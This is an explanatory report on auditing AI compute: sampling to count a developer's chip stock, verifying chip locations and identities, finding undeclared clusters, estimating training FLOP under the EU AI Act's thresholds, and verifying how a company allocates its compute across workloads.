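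The formula also assumes that chips go missing independently. Anyone who diverted 1,000 H100s would probably move them as 125 whole servers, so the auditor should treat the server as the item. With 125 of 12,500 servers missing, the formula gives a sample of about 296 servers, or 2,368 chips. If the auditor inspected only 38 full servers to cover a sample of 299 chips, the chance of noticing the loss would be about 32%.

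The correct sample isn't eight times as much work, because 299 chips drawn at random from the whole list will be in about 296 different servers. The error is to choose a few servers for convenience and count the eight chips in each as eight separate draws. Choosing a few buildings for convenience is worse, because if all 125 missing servers belong in the warehouse and the auditor never goes there, no sample from the data centres will reveal the loss.

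The auditor should also pick some servers on the floor and look them up in the list, because a sample drawn from the list cannot include a chip that the list omits.

### Identity checks, seals and the next visit

After reaching the right server, the auditor still needs to check the chip's identity. Anyone can print a new label, so the auditor compares the label with the serial number that the chip reports electronically. Newer chips can also prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside them.

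A key is harder to copy than a label, but it can still be extracted. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small-scale tests. This is promising, but an auditor would want to know how well it works on thousands of chips of the same model, and after repairs and driver updates.

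Installing seals and cameras after a count can reduce the work of the next one. A seal is a numbered fastening that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Seals work well on crates of spare chips, since the auditor can check the seal instead of scanning every chip again. They are less suitable for running servers, because technicians open these to replace failed parts and would have to explain each broken seal. For running servers, a camera at the loading dock may be more practical. It records equipment arriving and leaving without filming anyone's screen, although it can't identify the chips inside a crate.

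On the next visit, the auditor updates the balance equation, checks the seals and draws a fresh random sample. The auditor should sample new deliveries more heavily because nobody has inspected those chips before. The developer shouldn't be able to predict which servers or sites the auditor will choose.

### Inspecting chips to find a training run

Random inspection can also help detect a forbidden training run even when no chip is missing. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that firmware on each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. An inspector would first check that the serial number matches the one requested, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip, then read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of physical tampering. An owner that doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove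 the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

The inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in the run. Shavit's equation for the number of chips to inspect is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm / T

In this equation, s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of Tm days, and p is the desired chance of success. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the size of the fleet, and f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could do the run, so H/aTC is their share of the fleet. The term with e is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period.

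A training run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts 30 days needs roughly 3,800 H100s at full theoretical speed, or 3.8% of a fleet of 100,000. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will save at least one. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year, or about 64 a month, would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would take 24,300 inspections a year.

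These numbers are encouraging, but Shavit's guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice H, because a fingerprint isn't incriminating if the chip saved it before the run passed the limit. Several owners could also each lend a few chips to a shared run, which would make each owner's share hard to find, so Shavit considers monitoring all the world's chips as one fleet. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors at 1,000 chips each, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

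Without the firmware, an inspector can still check that the chip is there and that nobody has tampered with it, which is enough for a stock audit.

### Site visits, remote video and signal delay

Most of the research on cheaper alternatives to site visits comes from export control, where officials want to know whether chips have reached a country that isn't allowed to have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces these rules, carries out end-use checks abroad but has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests that exporters or outside auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet.

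| Method | Cost | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High, because of travel and staff time | That a particular chip is in a particular rack and shows no sign of tampering | Shows only the situation on the day |
| Remote video | Lower | Whatever the auditor asks staff to film | Staff could stage the scene or use synthetic video |
| Signal delay | Low | The greatest possible distance between a chip and a trusted server | Can't tell neighbouring buildings apart or find chips that are switched off |

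A signal-delay check, or ping, measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server whose location the auditor knows. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies after 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A cautious auditor would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 750 kilometres. A fast reply rules out most of the world because an operator can't make the signal travel faster than light. Operators can delay replies, however, so a slow one proves very little.

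*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that software alone could soon verify chips' locations fairly cheaply. IAPS also considers the method harder to fake than GPS and, though much less precise, precise enough for export control. The check still fails if someone extracts the chip's key, the weakness that Tee and Happel want to fix.

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues assessed five ways to check chips' locations: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation pings. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, but added that pings have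 serious limitations.

That result doesn't directly apply to a stock audit. A smuggled chip usually crosses a border, and a ping can often detect that. An auditor may instead want to know whether 125 servers are in hall C or in an undeclared building across the road, which a ping can't show. A ping also gives no information about the chips in the warehouse, because they are switched off.

Avellar recommends starting with delay checks and following up with video or a site inspection when something looks wrong. The same approach would work well for a stock audit. The developer could have every running chip respond to a ping at the cut-off, and the auditor could then inspect the warehouse, any chips that did not respond, and a random sample of the rest. Video would be useful for routine questions, such as whether a delivery has arrived, but CSET's finding that it isn't secure enough is a good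 reason not to base the count on it.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence. This software verifies where each chip is and whether it is genuine, so that export officials can audit the chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*. The company said the system already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep physically checking chips at customers' sites after shipment.

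Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that customers install on their servers to send data about their chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips get a cryptographic check of authenticity. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the developer in the example would not get this check for any of its 100,000 chips.

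According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), nobody outside Nvidia knows when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a cloud company that refuses. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia hasn't said how it will establish location during an audit. An earlier version estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. If the audits relied on inventory data alone, they would use a method that CSET considers insufficiently secure.

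The figure of 100,000 is under half the number of GPUs at Colossus 1, a single data centre, and it doesn't show how often the software would detect a diverted chip. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that the original version could do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Foreign cloud companies lose that choice under the new requirement, but the announcement doesn't extend it to American ones or to developers that run their own chips.

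An outside auditor could use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as one source of evidence, preferably with access to the underlying readings, because Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in reporting that they are where they should be. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at the Singapore company Megaspeed. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which it denies (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Huang's count may be right, but nobody outside Nvidia has confirmed it.

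Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify that exported AI chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations and make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, but it is not yet law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that in mid-November lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the Senate's annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

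The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among methods that include pings and on-site audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. She wants random or very short-notice inspections, so owners can't move equipment beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Another objection is that tracking could give someone the power to switch chips off. *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the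 bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip. Companies in China can rent chips in other countries over the internet, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that this supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November, but checking compliance requires customer records as well as locations.

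### Chips that nobody declared

To find undeclared chips, an auditor has to start with evidence from outside the declaration, and sales records are probably the best source. Very few companies make advanced accelerators, so a complete register of serial numbers could be used to track each chip from the factory. An auditor would ask chipmakers and resellers for the serial numbers of all chips they had shipped to the developer, its affiliates and its cloud providers, and look for any missing from the declaration. A government could do this for all developers at once by comparing everything the chipmakers sold with everything that owners declared.

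Such a register would start with gaps. Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate many of the chips sold before anyone kept track. Smuggling adds to the problem, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia has said that the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half of one percent. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because court cases include only the smuggling that somebody caught. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but this works only for shipments they already suspect.

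Satellite images and power records work much better for large sites than for small ones. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, along with a substation and cooling equipment that a satellite could see. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s could still do 10^25 FLOP in about two months, but it would need only about 7 megawatts, a normal load for a factory or an ordinary data centre.

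Power readings are also useful at declared sites. If a building draws 20 megawatts more than its declared chips and cooling could use, the auditor should ask what else is running there. Low consumption is much weaker evidence that there are no undeclared chips, since extra chips may be idle or switched off.

Whistleblowers can reveal a cluster that is too small to stand out in overhead images. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House still had to vote on it. The rewards would apply only to export violations, so an employee who knew of a legally bought but undeclared cluster would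 need to report it through the audit protocol's confidential channel.

Information exposed online can sometimes help locate chips. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet, listing 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at IP addresses that appeared to be in China. They included 32 B300s, a recent model under strict export licensing. Lava cautioned that the machines could be elsewhere, because traffic can pass through an intermediary, and that the finding didn't establish an export violation (The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026)).

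A finished model can also contain traces of the hardware. Developers fill a new model's weights with random numbers before training, and the pattern in these numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, reports finding the Blackwell pattern in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models, and says it could also estimate roughly how many chips the developers used.

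According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, the method works only on models with published weights and doesn't show where the chips were or whether the developer rented them. But if a developer had declared only Hopper chips and its model showed a Blackwell pattern, an auditor would have good reason to ask for cloud invoices.

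### Gathering the chips in monitored sites

The search would be simpler if the rules allowed large groups of chips in only a few places. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. Governments would locate existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

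The limit is low because the treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. At the training speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit would therefore make a banned run impractical outside the monitored sites, but someone could still do a smaller run there without getting the required approval.

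Gathering the chips would make them easier to count because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first. A large cluster anywhere else would also break the rules because of its location alone, so inspectors would not have to establish what it had computed.

The agreement would require owners to move working machines or accept permanent inspectors, and countries to accept foreign scrutiny of valuable infrastructure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

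Governments would also have to find the chips before they could gather them. The draft treaty relies on most of the methods above, plus intelligence agencies and challenge inspections. Small gaps could matter a lot at this scale. If a country had five million chips and declared 98% of them, the undeclared 100,000 would equal the entire stock of the developer in the example.

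## Measuring how much compute a training run used

An auditor who has confirmed the chip stock knows the most compute a developer could have used for training, but not how much it did use. Data centres have no meter that adds up FLOP, so the auditor has to estimate the total. One common method starts from the chips and how long they ran, and the other starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The two methods rely mostly on different records, so comparing their results can reveal mistakes that either would miss alone.

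### The hardware estimate

The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be calculated as C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the run reached. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for AI developers.

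Suppose the developer in the earlier example uses 50,000 of its H100s for a 90-day run. That is 7,776,000 seconds. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation:

50,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP

The workload log should record how many chips the job used and for how long. The serial numbers from the stock audit identify the chip model, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives its peak speed. If the number of chips changes during the run, the auditor can apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. For example, 30,000 chips for 30 days and 60,000 for the next 60 days come to the same total as 50,000 for 90 days.

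Utilisation is the weak point. It depends on the software, the network between the chips, and how often the job stops, and no invoice or data sheet records it. An error of five percentage points changes the total by about 14%:

| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 35% | 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP |

### The architecture estimate

The architecture estimate needs no information about the chips. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads. For a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

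C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP.

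If the model from the 90-day run has one trillion active parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 2.2 × 10^13, or 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP. This is within about 2% of the hardware estimate.

The auditor can get the number of parameters from the model's configuration file and compare it with the size of the saved weights. The auditor can calculate the number of tokens from the training log, where 1.1 million steps of 20 million tokens each make 22 trillion tokens. Developers guard these records much more closely than GPU-hour counts, so an auditor may need special arrangements to see them.

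Confusing active parameters with total parameters can make a compute estimate very inaccurate. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sections. If such a model had one trillion active parameters and ten trillion in total, using the total would make the estimate ten times too high. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters only for certain "dense" models, in which every token uses all of them.

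The auditor also has to count a token every time the developer trains the model on it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who counted each token only once would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. As a share of the estimate, the omitted computation is roughly the context length (how many tokens the model reads at once) divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a width of 16,384, that is about 4% with a context of 8,192 tokens and 67% with 131,072. Developers usually do most of their training with shorter contexts, but the auditor should check which lengths were used. The European Commission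 covers this in a footnote, but it compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, which looks like a mistake because practically any model would pass that test.

Newer designs may need their own formulas. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, research for the Commission, says that complex architectures make training compute hard to estimate and concludes that the field needs standardised methods.

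### Comparing the two estimates

Close agreement between the estimates supports them only if they are independent, and often they aren't. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × P and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the auditor puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result is the architecture estimate again, so the two would agree even if the developer had given the wrong number of parameters.

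The auditor can avoid this by calculating utilisation rather than assuming it. At full theoretical speed, the 50,000 chips could have done 3.85 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The architecture estimate is 1.32 × 10^26, so the implied utilisation is about 34%, which is believable for a large run. Meta, for example, reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model.

If the developer had declared only 11 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 17%. The run may have gone badly, or the chips may have done work that the declaration leaves out. An implied utilisation of 80% would also be suspicious, because the job probably used more chips than the log shows, or a faster number format.

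A developer can report a plausible utilization figure and still understate its compute by a lot. If the developer says the run reached 35% and the chips actually reached 45%, the difference is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the 10^25 threshold at which some of the rules discussed below apply. The auditor therefore needs evidence of how efficiently this job could run. The auditor could watch the developer run the same code for an hour on a small part of the cluster, although a small test may run more efficiently than the full job.

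Activity counters built into the chips also measure utilisation, but they count some work that the architecture estimate leaves out. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The counters would then give a total a third higher than the architecture estimate, even though both were correct.

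### The European Commission's rules

The most detailed official method for estimating training compute is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The Commission's website still listed that version in May 2026. The Commission plans to revise the guidelines when necessary, so an audit protocol should name the version it uses.

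The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A "provider" is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers may use either of the two estimates, or any other method, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

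The Commission uses several thresholds:

| Compute | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission will normally treat it as a general-purpose AI model |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class with systemic risk and adds safety duties |
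| More than a third of the original model's training compute, spent on modifying it | The company that made the changes normally becomes a provider too |

A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train the original. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the company can instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24), according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

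Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before they start a large pretraining run. If they expect it to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, and they report the estimate to two significant figures. If they expect it to stay below 10^25 FLOP, they should track compute throughout the model's life in case later training pushes the total above that threshold.

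The 30% margin is reasonable for an estimate that a company makes before training, but it would be far too loose for an audit of a finished run. For the 90-day run, it would allow anything from about 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, and still have met the Commission's standard of accuracy.

The Commission's examples show how much compute estimates depend on utilisation. For one model, the Commission takes 370,000 H100 GPU-hours from the developer's published description, assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the estimate would be 4.6 × 10^23. Both are well above 10^23, so the assumption doesn't affect whether the model exceeds that level, but an auditor checking a precise declaration would need a measured utilisation figure.

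These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand information and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers still produce the estimate themselves, and the guidelines don't require an outside auditor to check it.

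### What counts toward the total

Two honest people can use the same records and get very different totals if they include different work. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples:

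| Work | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
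| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning rollouts, but they fit this description well, so an auditor should probably include them.

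Rollouts can add a lot of compute to a training run. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on one trillion of them. Generation takes 10^25 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^24. Together they add about 12% to the compute used in the 90-day run. The auditor shouldn't apply the pretraining utilisation to generation, because chips usually reach a much smaller share of their peak speed when a model generates one token at a time.

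In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger parent. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a student that has 100 billion active parameters and is trained on 12 trillion tokens in total. Training the student takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes 4 × 10^24. On a plain reading of the guidelines, both count, so the total is 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP and the student is over the threshold. The 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent doesn't count. Leaving it out keeps the calculation manageable, but the student's total may then greatly understate how capable it is.

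Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. If each of two separately trained models took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though merging takes almost no compute. If both models started from the same pretraining run, the auditor should presumably count that run only once, though the guidelines don't discuss this case.

They also don't directly address how to count failed and repeated runs. A run that the developer abandons resembles an experiment that taught the researchers something, so the Commission might exclude it. It is harder to classify work that the developer loses in a crash and then repeats from the last saved copy of the model. If the developer lost four of the 90 days this way, the hardware estimate would include them, but the final model's token count would not.

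For an audit, it makes more sense to report two totals, one for the work that led to the final model and one that also includes failures and repeats. A rule that left out failed runs would give the developer a reason to call an embarrassing run a failure, and the auditor would have to decide whether it had really failed.

### Number formats and several sites

Chips can do arithmetic faster if each number has fewer bits. An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally toward the total, whatever the number format.

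The auditor therefore has to use the peak speed for the number format the job used. If the 90-day run reached 35% of the 8-bit peak, its training compute was 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and an auditor who used the 16-bit speed would get half that. Jobs often mix formats, which makes the hardware estimate less certain. The architecture estimate doesn't depend on the format, so it is especially useful for these jobs.

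A run can also take place at several sites. If three data centres each use 5,000 H100s for 30 days at 35% utilisation, each contributes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well below 10^25, but the total is about 1.35 × 10^25. The annex has no special rule for this, but its general rule on counting compute would require the developer to add together the compute from all the sites.

The auditor can do this only if the logs from each site use the same identifier for the run and record what the sites sent to one another. The problem is more serious under a treaty, where a government may want to hide a run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect attempts to evade a ban on large runs to be covert and perhaps highly distributed, with groups of around 5,000 chips working together. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even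 relatively small data centres.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

The auditor can work out the training compute of a run on mixed hardware by applying the hardware formula to each chip type and adding the results. This is simpler than converting the chips to H100-equivalents. The Commission suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type, but this is accurate only if all the chips ran for the same time at similar utilisation.

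H100-equivalents are more useful for describing a chip stock or adding up GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the chip type for every job, convert the hours into one unit and publish the ratios they used. The usual ratio is the chip's peak speed divided by the H100's, in the same number format. But many jobs depend just as much on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. With Nvidia's published specifications, the two measures give these ratios:

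| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export controls, is the clearest case of a chip for which a single performance ratio would be misleading. It is a poor chip for pretraining, which is mostly arithmetic, but a good one for generating text, which often depends on memory bandwidth.

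The choice of ratio can change what a disclosure seems to show. Suppose a company uses 40,000 H100s for training and 40,000 H20s to serve customers. Training takes up 87% of its compute when measured by arithmetic speed, but only 46% when measured by memory bandwidth. The company could pick whichever measure it preferred, unless the protocol's conversion table had already fixed the ratio. Even with a fixed ratio, the auditor should report the number of chips of each type alongside the converted total, so that readers can apply a different one.

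### Electricity as a third check

The electricity a data centre uses sets an upper limit on how much computing its chips could have done. This check is valuable because the power company can supply the readings independently of the developer's logs. At the earlier estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the 90-day run's 108 million GPU-hours would need about 151 gigawatt-hours.

Suppose the site's meter recorded only 100 gigawatt-hours. That would be enough for about 71 million GPU-hours, so either the declared hours are wrong or the chips used less power than the auditor assumed. The declared training compute could still be right, because 71 million GPU-hours at 53% utilisation would produce the same 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. That utilisation would be unusually high for such a large run, so the auditor should ask how the developer achieved it.

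A meter reading can match the declaration and still leave room for a large undeclared training run. If a busy H100 needed only 1.2 kilowatts, 151 gigawatt-hours could supply 126 million GPU-hours, 18 million more than declared. At 35% utilisation, those extra hours could do 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the Commission's threshold for systemic risk. To set a safe upper limit on the compute used, the auditor should therefore assume the lowest power that a busy chip could plausibly draw and the fastest number format the job could have used.

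The auditor can narrow this range by installing meters on the racks. A meter for the whole building also covers offices, perhaps other tenants, and cooling, which varies with the weather. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers' technical documentation under the AI Act includes both computational resources and energy consumption, so an EU regulator could already ask for the two figures and check whether they are consistent.

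*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes a stronger version for treaties. Verifiers would estimate total compute using power meters and other sensors outside the chips, then check that the declared jobs add up to that total. This would require tamper-proof enclosures for the servers, and a way to predict the highest utilisation a given job could reach and the power it would draw. Baker and colleagues list both as unsolved problems and think that states could probably get around such sensors until there is substantial progress.

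Auditors can also learn very little from electricity readings about what the chips computed, although Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code could help verifiers tell jobs apart by their power use. An auditor needs the workload logs to find out how the developer divided its chips' time among jobs.

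## Checking what a cluster's time was spent on

A developer can pass a count of its chips and correctly report the size of its largest training run without outsiders knowing what most of the chips were doing. To address this, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures on 10 November 2026. These are regular, audited reports on how a company divides its compute. Lifland, who wrote the proposal, would like the results to be public but thinks it is more important that the record is checked.

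The disclosure covers all of a company's compute because large training runs are only part of AI development. A company that postpones its next big run can keep improving its algorithms through small experiments, which an auditor who looked only for large runs would miss. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused ideas a "software overhang". Progress could jump when the big runs resume, and competitors could steal the ideas in the meantime.

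Dean and Larsen published a detailed procedure a week later. In it, the company logs every workload, adds up the GPU-hours, classifies the work, estimates how much compute was idle and publishes each category's share of the compute. A third party then verifies these shares.

### What each log entry contains

A workload can be anything from a three-month training run to a single customer's question. Every entry gives the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

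| Field | Research and development | Serving customers | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of the job | API key or login | API key | Owner of the job |
| Model | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Number of tokens | Number of tokens | Number of tokens |
| Transcript | Not required | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
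| Does it feed into training? | Not required | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Links to other work | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it | None | AI research jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account sending requests to a model. Transcripts are unavailable for "zero data retention" customers, whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their prompts and the model's answers. For these customers, the auditor can see only the account, the model and the number of tokens.

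The log links jobs back to the projects they came from because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a safety researcher's agent launches forty training experiments, the auditor can trace each one to the researcher's project. Without the links, the purpose of those experiments would not be obvious.

Inference is harder to log than training because a server usually handles many requests at once, some from customers and some from the company's own staff, and the company has to divide the chips' time between them. If customers accounted for 70% of the tokens that eight chips processed in an hour, the company might log 5.6 GPU-hours of customer use. But reading a prompt takes less chip time per token than writing an answer, so counting only the written tokens could give quite a different split. The audit protocol should set one rule for the split before the audited period starts.

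### From the log to the published shares

The company converts its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the workloads into "capabilities" and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running internal inference to support these activities.

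They suggest using both AI and people for the sorting. AI would have to do most of it because there is far too much for people to read, but using AI would be expensive and its mistakes could be hard to spot. METR, the outside assessor that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, METR relied heavily on AI to read them, spent roughly $400,000 on API credits, and still had doubts about whether the AI's account was accurate. That was for a single incident, whereas a company that publishes every two weeks would have to classify its whole workload each time. The auditor should therefore have people re-read a random sample of what the AI has sorted.

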